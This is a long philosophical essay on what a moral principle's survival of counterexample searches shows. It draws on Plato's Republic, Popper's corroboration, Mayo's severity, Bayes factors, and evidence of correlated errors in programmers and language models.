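# What a moral principle's survival of strong counterexample search would show

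## Principles, counterexamples and what survival means

A moral principle is a general claim about what is right, wrong, permitted or better, meant to hold for every case of a stated kind. Examples are that lying is always wrong and that one must always keep a promise. Philosophers cannot measure whether such a claim is true, so they mostly look for counterexamples, which are cases where the principle implies one verdict but the correct verdict, as far as anyone can tell, is different. One good counterexample refutes a principle that allows no exceptions. It is much less clear what to conclude when people have searched hard and found none, since the principle may be true or the search may have been poor.

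The standard illustration comes from Plato's *Republic*, written about 2,400 years ago. Socrates asks Cephalus what the greatest good is that his money has done him. Cephalus answers that it has spared him from having to cheat anyone, and that he can die without owing sacrifices to a god or money to a man. From this reply Socrates draws a definition of justice as telling the truth and giving back what one has received. He then asks Cephalus to suppose that a friend in his right mind lends you his weapons, later goes mad, and demands them back. Socrates presumes everyone would admit that you should not return them, and that you should not tell the man nothing but the truth while he is in that state. Cephalus agrees, and his son Polemarchus takes over the argument.

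Socrates' example is very close to the centre of what Greeks meant by justice. Banks were rare, and according to a note in Paul Shorey's translation of Plato, returning a deposit was the typical instance of just conduct throughout antiquity. He took the standard case of doing right and changed one fact, the lender's state of mind.

The principle here is Cephalus's definition, and the case is the friend who has gone mad. The verdict that follows from the definition (give the weapons back) conflicts with the one Cephalus reaches when he considers the case itself (don't). Socrates is the searcher, the person, group or program that proposes cases against a principle. Cephalus is the judge, whoever decides whether a proposed case really counts against it. A philosopher working alone usually does both jobs. It helps to keep them separate, as the dialogue does, because a searcher fails by not thinking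 of the case, while a judge fails by getting the verdict wrong.

Cephalus gives in quickly, though he did not have to. McAleer sets out the argument in *Fathers and Sons*, a chapter of a commentary on the dialogue. If the definition implies that returning the weapons is just, and returning them is not just, then the definition is false. The argument is valid, but Cephalus could have rejected a premise. He could have insisted that one ought to return the weapons, which philosophers call biting the bullet. He could have denied that his definition implies that returning them is just. Or he could have said that the definition holds for the most part and was never meant to cover madmen. McAleer finds the bullet-biting reply implausible, since most people are surer of their judgments about particular cases than of general principles. Philosophers have long disputed when a judge is entitled to such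 replies, but if any of the three succeeds, the case is not a counterexample to the definition.

The reply that a principle holds only for the most part is an old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Aristotle thought that moral generalizations could do no better, and some modern particularists deny that there are any exceptionless moral principles. The same entry distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market is but is useless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is decent advice but explains nothing. A single bad case doesn't refute a guide, which can misfire now and then and still be worth following, but it does refute a standard put forward without exceptions, which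 is the kind of claim at issue here. Someone who already believes that no such standard is true will take every survival as a sign that the search was inadequate or the principle empty, but for everyone else the question is open.

### Four explanations of survival

Survival is the outcome in which a search ends with no counterexample that the judges accept. It is an event, with particular searchers and particular judges in it. Had Cephalus left for his sacrifice a few minutes earlier, his definition would have survived the conversation. Four things can produce the outcome:

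1. The principle is true. If it is always wrong to kill a person merely out of curiosity about how difficult it would be, nobody finds an exception because there is none.
2. The principle is false, but no searcher reached the case that shows it. People who have only ever borrowed from sane neighbours may believe all their lives that one must always return what one borrows.
3. The principle is false and a searcher did propose the case, but the judges dismissed it. If it is sometimes right to lie, Kant made this mistake when he heard the case of a murderer asking where his victim was hiding and still held that lying is always wrong.
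4. The principle has too little content for any case to contradict it. "Give each person what is due to him" fits returning the madman's weapons and fits keeping them.

Someone who hears only that a principle survived cannot tell which of these happened.

The example about curiosity comes from Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, which reports wide agreement that killing from curiosity or a bad mood is no exception to the wrongness of killing, and that killing an attacker in necessary self-defence is a permissible exception. So the claim that killing is always wrong fails, while the much narrower claim that killing from curiosity is wrong looks safe. It looks safe partly because it covers few situations in which to search for counterexamples, and for the same reason it settles little about war, punishment or euthanasia. Its truth is also still an inference, because the agreement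 Väyrynen reports is itself a case of a claim surviving the search for counterexamples.

The writer Benjamin Constant objected that Kant's principle that lying is always wrong made it a crime to lie to a murderer about a friend whom the murderer is pursuing. Moran and von Platz explain in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, an entry on Kant's essay of that name, that Kant accepted this implication. He held that one must answer truthfully when asked, even if only a lie might save the friend. Interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse", according to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*. Kant's principle therefore survived Constant's search if survival depends on which cases Kant accepted, but not if it depends on which cases his readers accepted.

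Dismissing a case need not be a mistake, though. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. As Weatherson (2003) notes in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, they rarely deny that punishing an innocent person seems wrong, but argue that in certain rare cases it is not. Weatherson counts a case as a counterexample whenever most people have the intuition that the theory gets it wrong, so a true theory can have counterexamples in his sense. Here, a case counts only if the principle conflicts with the correct verdict, as far as the judges can tell. If the judges are right to dismiss a case, it was never a counterexample, and the principle may simply be true. Mistaken dismissals, unlike correct ones, could explain how a false principle survived.

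An empty principle is harder to spot than one that misses a case, and the next pages of the *Republic* show why. Polemarchus defends his father with a saying of the poet Simonides, that it is just to render to each his due. Socrates returns to the deposited weapons, which are in a sense due to their owner but ought not to be returned while he is out of his mind. Polemarchus agrees, but the saying survives because he and Socrates conclude that Simonides must have meant something else by "due". Socrates can attack the saying only once Polemarchus commits himself to a meaning, that justice gives benefits to friends and harm to enemies. He observes that people misjudge one another, so a man who followed this rule would sometimes harm good people who had done no wrong. Polemarchus narrows the rule to friends who really are good and enemies who really are bad. He gives up this version too when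 Socrates answers that harming people makes them worse, and so more unjust, which cannot be the work of a just man.

So the saying was safe from counterexamples as long as nobody knew what it ruled out. Roman law then long used the bare formula as *suum cuique*, "to each his own". *Servari enim justitia* (2005) reports that many philosophers consider the modern concept of justice "an empty logical formula", since *suum cuique* does not specify whether what a person receives is good or bad. It also notes that the German version, *Jedem das Seine*, stood on the gateway of the Buchenwald concentration camp. The formula may still be true, and hardly anyone thinks that people should not get what is due to them. But its survival over two millennia is no evidence for any particular view of what is due to whom.

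Principles can also become empty gradually, by acquiring exceptions. Väyrynen starts from the claim that any promise ought to be kept, which is easy to refute because breaking a promise is sometimes the only way to save a life. A defender can retreat to the claim that promises ought to be kept except where an exception is permissible. The life-saving case no longer counts against this, and if nobody can say beforehand which exceptions are permissible, no other case will either. Väyrynen answers this worry, which others had raised, by arguing that the reason behind a principle determines its exceptions. For example, if lying is wrong because it wears away people's trust in each other's word, then lies told in the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie, are harmless as long as the mistrust stays inside the game. If lying is instead wrong because the listener is owed the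 truth, then lying in Diplomacy is fine because the players agreed to it, and lying to a death-squad agent hunting an activist is fine because he has no right to know where she is.

Both accounts permit the lies in the game, but they disagree about a lie that nobody will ever discover, told to a friend who has every right to the truth. If lying is wrong only because it damages trust, there is little or no reason against telling this lie, but if the friend is owed the truth, there is a reason against it even if he never finds out. A case like this could therefore count against either account, but not against the bare phrase "except where permissible". This suggests a way to check a hedged principle before any search begins, which is to ask its defenders to describe a case that would make them give the principle up if the judges accepted the verdict.

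### What "true" can mean here

Asking whether a principle is true makes sense even without moral facts, which many people doubt exist. A moral realist holds that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, much as there is a correct answer about the cube root of 729 (the comparison is McAleer's), and that a true principle fits those facts. Someone who does not believe in moral facts can take "true" to mean that the principle agrees with the verdicts people would reach on reflection. John Rawls gave the best-known account of such reflection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes in detail. One begins with judgments made when one is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain, then adjusts principles and judgments to each other, in the light of every relevant argument, until they agree. Some realists treat the result as evidence of objective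 moral truth, while Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no such truths. Anyone who uses the non-realist reading has to say whose reflection counts, because different people may reach different conclusions. On both readings, a principle can be false while everybody accepts it, because the verdicts people give today may differ from the moral facts or from the verdicts they would give after thinking longer. The four explanations of survival therefore apply on either view.

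### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, the number of cases raised against a principle depended on how many people tried to think of some. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made cases easy to produce. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) reports 7,200 rounds in which one copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition and another repaired the definition. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used a short set of instructions to get 600 moral dilemmas from three commercial models for a study of persuasion, with each dilemma written to probe stated moral principles. Anyone with a principle to defend can now run a search of this size, and reports that a principle survived thousands of cases will become common. The number of cases in such a report mainly affects how likely the search was to reach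 a damaging one. It doesn't protect against judges who dismiss good cases, and a principle that excludes nothing will survive any number of them.

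## What passing a test shows, according to Popper, Mayo and Bayes

Scientists have the same difficulty as people who defend moral principles. They cannot prove that all swans are white, however many white swans they see, but one black swan refutes the claim. Philosophers of science disagree about what, if anything, a theory gains when it passes a test. Karl Popper (1902–1994), who did most to put refutation at the centre of the subject, held that passing tests gives no reason to think a theory true. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that it does, provided the test would very probably have exposed an error. Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of probability, try to calculate how much more probable the theory has become.

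### Popper's corroboration

Popper began from David Hume's argument that experience cannot justify our expectation that the future will resemble the past, because any appeal to experience already assumes it. Popper concluded that science must do without inferences from observed cases to general laws. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (German 1935, English 1959), he described scientists as guessing at a theory, deducing predictions from it and then trying to show that the predictions are wrong. He called a theory "corroborated" when these attempts fail.

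Popper held that a theory is corroborated only by the results of sincere attempts to overthrow it. Agreement with past observations is not enough, because anyone can make up any number of theories that agree with them. He judged corroboration by the severity of the tests rather than the number of successes, and an exact value is easier to test severely. He therefore considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge on an electron better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, although people have seen a great many black crows and made comparatively few measurements of the charge. He also thought that the first few tests of a kind add much more corroboration than later ones, unless the later ones take the theory into a new field. By that standard, a thousand stories about missed lunch appointments corroborate the principle that one must keep one's promises little more than the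 first few did, but a promise extracted at gunpoint tests it in a new field.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, every genuine theory forbids certain events. The more a theory forbids, the more ways it can be wrong, and the more strongly passing a test corroborates it. Palmists' successful prophecies do not corroborate palmistry, because they are so cautious and imprecise that they were likely to come true anyway.

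Popper denied that corroboration is a probability. If "lying is always wrong" is true, then "lying to a friend is always wrong" is true too, so the broad principle can never be more probable than the narrow one, whatever the evidence. But the broad principle has more possible counterexamples, and if people searched hard and found none, Popper would call it the better corroborated. A quantity that can be higher for the less probable claim cannot be a probability. Popper remarked that someone who only wanted to be probably right should say very little, or better still nothing. Corroboration also needs a date, while truth does not. A principle can be well corroborated up to 1800 and refuted later, but if it is false now, it was also false in 1800.

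Popper wrote mostly about physics, but in "Facts, Standards, and Truth", a 1962 addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he argued that people can learn from their mistakes in morality as well. According to *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a chapter of an online guide to the book, he considered intellectual and moral relativism the main philosophical malady of the time. He distinguished standards from facts because people propose and adopt standards, and no fact settles which ones they should adopt. He also thought that nobody has a criterion for telling when a standard is absolutely right, but that people can still find faults in a standard and improve it. For example, he considered the golden rule a good standard that becomes better if one treats others, where reasonable, as they want to be treated. The improvement deals with cases such as a host who loves whisky and presses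 it on a guest who does not drink.

Popper thought that observations were open to dispute, as judgments about cases are, though a judgment seems a much weaker test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, on his view, any report of an observation may be mistaken, and so may any check on it. Testing has to stop somewhere, so scientists agree to accept certain reports for the time being. In the same way, Socrates and Cephalus agree that one should not return the madman's weapons, and go on from there. The encyclopedia notes the objection that rival camps may not agree on what they observed, in which case nobody ever refutes anything. Moral philosophers are in that position more often than physicists are, as when Constant and Kant disagreed about lying to the murderer.

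### Why rely on the survivor?

Suppose a doctor has to decide tomorrow whether to break a promise to a patient, and consults a principle about promises that has survived every case so far. On Popper's account, its survival gives her no reason to expect it to be right tomorrow. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection about scientific predictions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that corroboration concerns only past performance, and that any number of untested theories agree with the same past results but disagree about the future, so corroboration gives no reason to choose the corroborated theory for making predictions. Peter Urbach added that Popper gave every universal law a probability of zero, so a corroborated law is no more probable than a refuted one.

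A Popperian can answer Urbach fairly easily. We know that the refuted theory is false, whereas the corroborated one may be true, and that is reason enough to drop the refuted one. This reply does not answer Salmon, because the doctor is choosing among principles that nobody has refuted, including some that nobody has tried to refute.

Alan Musgrave, a former research assistant of Popper's, attempted a fuller reply. He separates a reason for believing a theory from a reason why the theory is true. Pascal's wager, for example, gives a person a reason to believe in God (the reward if God exists) but no evidence that God exists. Musgrave argues that it is likewise reasonable to believe the theory that has best withstood serious criticism, even though its survival does not show that it is true or probable.

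Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, accepts that a reason to believe a claim need not be a reason for the claim itself. Her example is a patient who tolerates treatment better if he believes that he can will his disease away, and who therefore has a reason to believe it even if no patient has ever done so. But she disputes that "best withstood criticism" is a good rule for forming beliefs. The first theory proposed about a subject meets this standard because it has no rivals, and so does a theory that has been tested slightly less badly than the alternatives. A rule that recommends such theories will often recommend false ones. Musgrave concedes that his defence of the rule is circular and that people could defend rules he considers crazy in the same way. This leaves little of the reply beyond the advice to prefer what one has criticised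 most. David Miller, another former assistant of Popper's, has continued to defend a view of this kind, but many philosophers of science have given it up.

Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, thinks Popper went wrong at his starting point. Norton admires how rigorously Popper followed Hume's argument to its conclusion, but says that successful sciences do not work as Popper said they should. When critics attacked evolutionary biology and climate science, scientists defended them by arguing that the evidence strongly supported their theories. Darwin himself wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many classes of facts so well. Norton adds that such support depends on the evidence alone, not, as in Popper's account, on the order in which people made guesses and tried to refute them. However, when a moral principle has survived a search for counterexamples,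 much of the evidence is about how people searched.

### Mayo's severity requirement

According to Mayo, results count in favour of a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. For example, a proofreader who finds no errors on a page gives good evidence that the page has none if she nearly always catches them, but almost no evidence if she read only the title. The severity of a search for counterexamples to a moral principle is the probability that it would have found a flaw in the principle if there were one.

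Popper often used similar words, but Mayo argues that he never supplied such tests. He required that a theory predict a result that its existing rivals do not. This does not make the result improbable if the theory is false, because some rival that nobody has yet proposed, part of what philosophers call the "catchall", might predict the same result. Popper's demand for sincerity does not help either, since he admitted that nobody could formalise it. A devoted follower of Kant might search sincerely for exceptions to the rule against lying and never think of one, while a critic who only wants to embarrass Kant might quickly think of the murderer at the door.

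Alan Chalmers, another philosopher of science, argued that the problem of unknown rivals also applies to Mayo's own account. In *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, Mayo quotes him asking how a false theory could have passed a test. It might be right about that experiment and wrong elsewhere, or a different theory that makes the same prediction about the experiment might be true. Because these possibilities are always open, Chalmers concluded that no theory, not even a low-level experimental law, can pass a severe test. He thought that scientists accept theories on the weaker ground that it would be an amazing coincidence if a false theory got a wide variety of unconnected phenomena right.

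Mayo answers that Chalmers has unfairly defined the alternative to fit every result so far. One can say of any claim, however well tested, that it is false in some unknown way that agrees with those results. Anyone who accepted this objection would reject every true claim, and a method that is sure to miss the truth is a bad one. She says that severity never meant infallibility. She adds that the objection would defeat Chalmers's own argument from coincidence, since one could always say that an unknown rival explains the coincidence.

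Mayo concedes that a test may support only part of a theory. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions found that starlight bends near the sun, as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted. Other theories of gravity predicted the same bending, so the result did not severely test the whole of Einstein's theory. In response, physicists built a framework that covered many theories of gravity, which let them test claims about gravity without assuming any one theory was correct. Mayo's rule is to accept the parts of a theory that tests have severely probed and to keep testing the rest.

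Mayo's answer works against a rigged moral rival such as "one must keep one's promises, except in circumstances that nobody has thought of", because people could add that clause to any principle, true or false. It does not work against a rival with a specific exception. If every case in a search involved promises between healthy adults, then "one must keep one's promises, except those made to the dying" is an ordinary untested rival, and the search has supported only a principle about promises between healthy adults.

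Chalmers's worry is also more serious in ethics than in physics. Mayo argues that someone who has studied how high-level radiation exposure affects blood vessels can draw conclusions about other people with the same exposure, because researchers can check that the relevant conditions hold. Moral philosophers rarely know in advance which conditions are relevant. Cephalus, for example, did not foresee that the lender's sanity would matter. To show that a search was severe, its defenders need some evidence that it would have found relevant conditions of this kind. They could get this evidence by running the search on principles already known to be false.

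### The Bayesian calculation

To apply Bayes' theorem here, Bayesians need the prior, which is the probability before the search that the principle is true, and the detection rate d, which is the chance that one search finds an accepted counterexample if the principle is false. Suppose d is 0.3 and ten people search independently.

1. If the principle is true, there is nothing to find. As long as the judges do not accept a bad case by mistake, the principle survives with probability 1.
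2. If the principle is false, one search misses the flaw with probability 1 − d, which is 0.7. Two independent searches both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and n searches all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. For ten searches this is 0.7^10, or about 0.028.
3. Survival is therefore 1/(1 − d)^n times as probable if the principle is true as if it is false. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and here it is 1/0.028, or about 35.
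4. The odds that the principle is true after the search are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 35 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. A prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, which become 35 to 9, or a probability of 0.80.

Both numbers that go into the calculation matter a great deal, as the results of ten searches show:

| Probability before the searches | Afterwards, if d = 0.3 | Afterwards, if d = 0.05 |
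|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

With a detection rate of 0.05, the Bayes factor for ten searches is only 1.7. A hundred such searches would give a factor of about 169, so many weak searches can give stronger evidence than a few good ones. This holds only if the searches are independent, which they are not if the searchers would all overlook the same case. The factor also falls if judges sometimes accept bad counterexamples. If each search had a one in ten chance of wrongly rejecting a true principle, that principle would survive ten searches only 35% of the time, and the factor would drop from 35 to about 12.

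Popper objected to one proposed measure of a theory's probability because it would depend on the experimenter's training and skill. The Bayes factor for a moral search also depends on the searchers' skill, since d is higher for better searchers. A Bayesian will say it should, for the same reason that one trusts a good proofreader more than a bad one.

The calculation is also compatible with Popper's argument that corroboration is not a probability. Suppose the principle that lying is always wrong has a prior of 0.1, and the principle that lying to a friend is always wrong has a prior of 0.5. Ten searches for exceptions to the broad principle fail, and each had a 0.3 chance of finding an exception if one existed, whether or not it involved a friend. The probability of the broad principle rises to 0.80 and that of the narrow one to 0.89. The narrow principle is still more probable, as Popper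 said it must be, but the Bayes factor is about 35 for the broad principle and about 8 for the narrow one. Popper's corroboration therefore behaves much like a Bayes factor, and a Bayesian can agree with him that a bold claim gains more by surviving.

### How vague principles survive

If no case could contradict a principle, no search can find a counterexample to it, so d is 0. The probability that it survives is 1 whether it is true or false, so the Bayes factor is 1 however many searches there are. Failed searches therefore don't change the probability of a principle like "give each person his due".

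In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled that when he was a young man in Vienna, his friends who admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw evidence for these thinkers' theories everywhere: "Whatever happened always confirmed it." To explain the problem, he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save it. A Freudian could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, the redirecting of a base desire into something admirable. Because Freud's theory could explain either act, neither is evidence for it.

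Most vague principles rule something out. "Treat people with respect" clearly rules out spitting at a stranger, but a defender can argue that almost any less obvious case involves respect of some kind. Such a principle has a small d, because searchers will find few cases that the judges agree it gets wrong. It may look stronger than a precise rule that someone refuted in a week, but only because it was at less risk of refutation.

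Defenders can also protect a principle by changing it whenever a counterexample turns up. Polemarchus narrowed his rule to fit the case of the misjudged friend. The new rule would have fit that case whether it was true or false, so the case has a Bayes factor of 1. Chalmers makes the same point about science: a theory's agreement with the phenomena is no coincidence if someone adjusted the theory to match them. After a revision, the count of failed searches for counterexamples has to start again, at least for the part that changed.

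Popper accepted some changes of this kind. When astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied, they supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it and worked out where that planet had to be. In 1846, observers found Neptune. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without saying what else we should expect to see if that were true. A revised moral principle can likewise earn credit if the revision implies correct verdicts on cases other than the one that prompted it.

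### Particularists, generalists and the prior

Some people disagree about what a principle's survival shows because they started with different priors, and moral particularists start with a very low prior for any principle. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a fact which is a reason to do something in one situation may be no reason at all in another. Ordinarily, having borrowed a book from you is a reason for me to return it. If I find out that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I no longer have even a weak reason to give it back to you. He believes moral reasons generally work this way, and therefore expects any principle with real content to fail somewhere.

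A generalist, who thinks morality consists of principles, can reply that the example only shows that the principle was badly stated, and amend it to "One should return things to their rightful owners." Dancy can look for a situation that defeats the new version, such as a rightful owner who has gone mad and wants his weapons, and the generalist can amend it again. They disagree about whether this process ends. If a short list of conditions is enough, some amended principle is true, and we should expect it to survive. If the list never ends, every version is false, and a version that has survived has exceptions that nobody has found yet.

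With a detection rate d of 0.3 and independent searches, a person with a prior of 0.5 needs nine failed searches to reach a probability of 0.95. A person with a prior of 0.1 needs fifteen, and one with a prior of 0.001 needs twenty-eight. Particularists who were still unmoved after a hundred such searches would have to be certain that every contentful principle has exceptions, in which case their prior is 0 and no evidence can change it, or they would have to doubt the detection rate or the independence of the searches. Their theory gives them some reason for doubt, since it implies that exceptions can come from combinations of circumstances that nobody thought relevant, which searchers are likely to miss. A particularist may therefore put d at 0.05 where a generalist puts it at 0.3, and the two will disagree about how strongly the failed searches support the principle as well as about its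 prior probability.

Generalists need not have a high prior for a given principle either, because believing that some exceptionless principles are true does not require believing any particular one. If there are ten incompatible accounts of when lying is wrong, at most one is correct, so someone who finds them equally plausible should give each a probability of at most 0.1.

### Where the three accounts part

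Popper, Mayo and a Bayesian would all give Cephalus's definition of justice little credit for lasting him a lifetime before Socrates questioned it, because there is no sign that anyone had seriously tried to refute it. They would also agree that the number of cases in a search matters less than the chance that one of them would have exposed a flaw if there was one.

Popper, Mayo and Bayesians disagree about what it shows when a principle survives a good search for counterexamples. Suppose a hospital is considering the rule that doctors must never deceive a competent patient, and ten able critics have failed to find an exception. Popper would advise the hospital to keep the rule for now while still trying to refute it, but he would not say that the rule was any more likely to be right about the next patient. Mayo would let the hospital accept the rule for the kinds of patient the critics considered,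 if there was good reason to think they would have found an exception had one existed. She would not assign the rule a probability, whereas a Bayesian would, and would need a prior to calculate it.

If d is 0.3, the severity of the ten searches is 1 − 0.028, or about 0.97. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 also gets a probability of about 0.97, so the two are easily confused, but a prior of 0.01 lowers the probability to 0.26 and leaves the severity unchanged. If one of a hundred candidate principles is true, ten searches against each will eliminate about 96 of the 99 false ones. The true one and about three false ones will survive, so most of the principles that pass this test of severity 0.97 are false.

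A defender of severity can answer that the hospital's rule did not come from a pool of a hundred, and that the share of true principles in an imaginary pool has no bearing on how well the critics tested this one. That reply is fair when somebody has proposed a single principle for reasons specific to it, but poor when somebody has used a language model to write a hundred principles, tested them all and published the survivors. In that case the pool is real, and readers need to know how many principles were in it.

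## Searchers that miss the same cases

The physicist Arthur Eddington, in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), imagined a man who studies sea life with a net whose mesh is two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When an onlooker objects that small fish would slip through, the man replies that what his net can't catch isn't fish. Eddington was writing about the limits of physics, but people who search for counterexamples can make the same mistake. A thousand catches without a small fish are not evidence that the sea has none, because small fish would slip through the net however many there were.

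The Bayes factor of 35 for ten failed searches depends on the searches being independent. Searchers who read the same books and worry about the same things tend to miss the same cases, so ten failed searches by them are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### How a shared blind spot limits the evidence

The shared blind spot b is the chance, given that the principle is false, that all its counterexamples lie where every searcher or judge used would miss them. It changes the calculation as follows:

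1. If the principle is false, there is a probability b that all its counterexamples are in the blind spot. In that case it survives every search.
2. There is a probability 1 − b that at least one counterexample is within reach. In that case n searches all miss with probability (1 − d)^n, as before.
3. A false principle therefore survives with probability b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n, and the Bayes factor is 1 divided by that.

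More searching shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first alone. The probability that a false principle survives never falls below b, and the Bayes factor never exceeds 1/b. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.3, a false principle survives ten searches with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 0.22, and the factor is 4.5 instead of 35. Further searches add almost nothing:

| Failed searches (d = 0.3) | Bayes factor if b = 0 | If b = 0.05 | If b = 0.2 |
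|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 35 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 20 | about 1,250 | 19.7 | 4.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 20 | 5 |

If the blind spot b is 0.2, surviving the search can raise a prior of 0.5 to at most 0.83 and a prior of 0.1 to at most 0.36. Raising 0.5 to 0.95 means multiplying the odds by 19, which requires b to be below about 0.053. The blind spot also limits severity. When b is 0.2, the search has at most a 0.8 chance of exposing a flaw.

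A thousand searches can provide no more evidence than one. Suppose someone runs a search with a detection rate of 0.3, then repeats it a thousand times on the same cases with the same judges. If the first search misses a flaw, the repeats will too. A false principle therefore still survives with probability 0.7, and the factor stays at 1.4.

Judges belong in the definition of b because they, like searchers, can share a blind spot. For example, the man with the net judged badly when he ruled that small fish were not fish.

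Searchers can also tend to miss the same cases even when they have some chance of finding every one. Suppose half of all false principles have an easy flaw, which a search finds with probability 0.5, and half have a hard one, which it finds with probability 0.1. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but ten failed searches now give a factor of only 5.7, because a false principle that has survived them almost certainly has a hard flaw. Further searching still helps, since a hundred failed searches give a factor of about 75,000. If searches had no chance of finding the hard flaws, those flaws would be a blind spot.

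Raising the ceiling requires adding searchers and judges with different blind spots, since even a million more searches by the first group would leave it unchanged. If the newcomers would catch half of the flaws that the first group cannot see, b falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the ceiling rises from 5 to 10.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Nobody can measure b for moral principles directly, because that would take a list of false principles whose flaws nobody has noticed. Software engineers can measure something similar, because they can check whether a program's output is right. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a million.

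In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

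The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved both universities, which were across the country from each other.

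About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. In one task, students could work out whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Searchers who leave out a whole kind of case make much the same mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that ordinary testing may remove individual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same happens in ethics, the flaws left in an old and much-debated principle will mostly be ones that its critics tend to miss.

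Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students blamed it on a casual programming process, inadequate testing, a small problem and the use of a class project. They said their own experiment, with stricter development rules, had turned up very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They added that the newer UCLA study did not test independence because it counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures. The distinction matters because seemingly unrelated faults in Knight and Leveson's programs often caused failures on the same input.

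Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, although their reply gives only their side of the dispute. Their strongest evidence is a later NASA project with twenty programs from four universities, which again found that failures were not independent. One of their critics, John Kelly, worked on the project and co-wrote the published paper with Knight, Eckhardt, Caglayan and others (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, 1991). Knight and Leveson claimed only that people should not calculate the benefits of voting as if the versions failed independently, not that voting was useless.

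Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment can justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Similarly, checking a claim that b is one in a thousand would take thousands of known false principles.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller.

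Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But at least one group in twenty failed on 419 inputs, presumably because two of its three programs shared a mistake. Voting removes errors that only one program in a group makes, but not errors that the majority makes.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Someone who attacks a principle with language models from several companies may find that the models miss the same counterexamples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and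 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A model that judges counterexamples may dismiss a good case for the same reason the searching models failed to think of it.

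More recent studies have found the same pattern in other subjects:

- **Law.** On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
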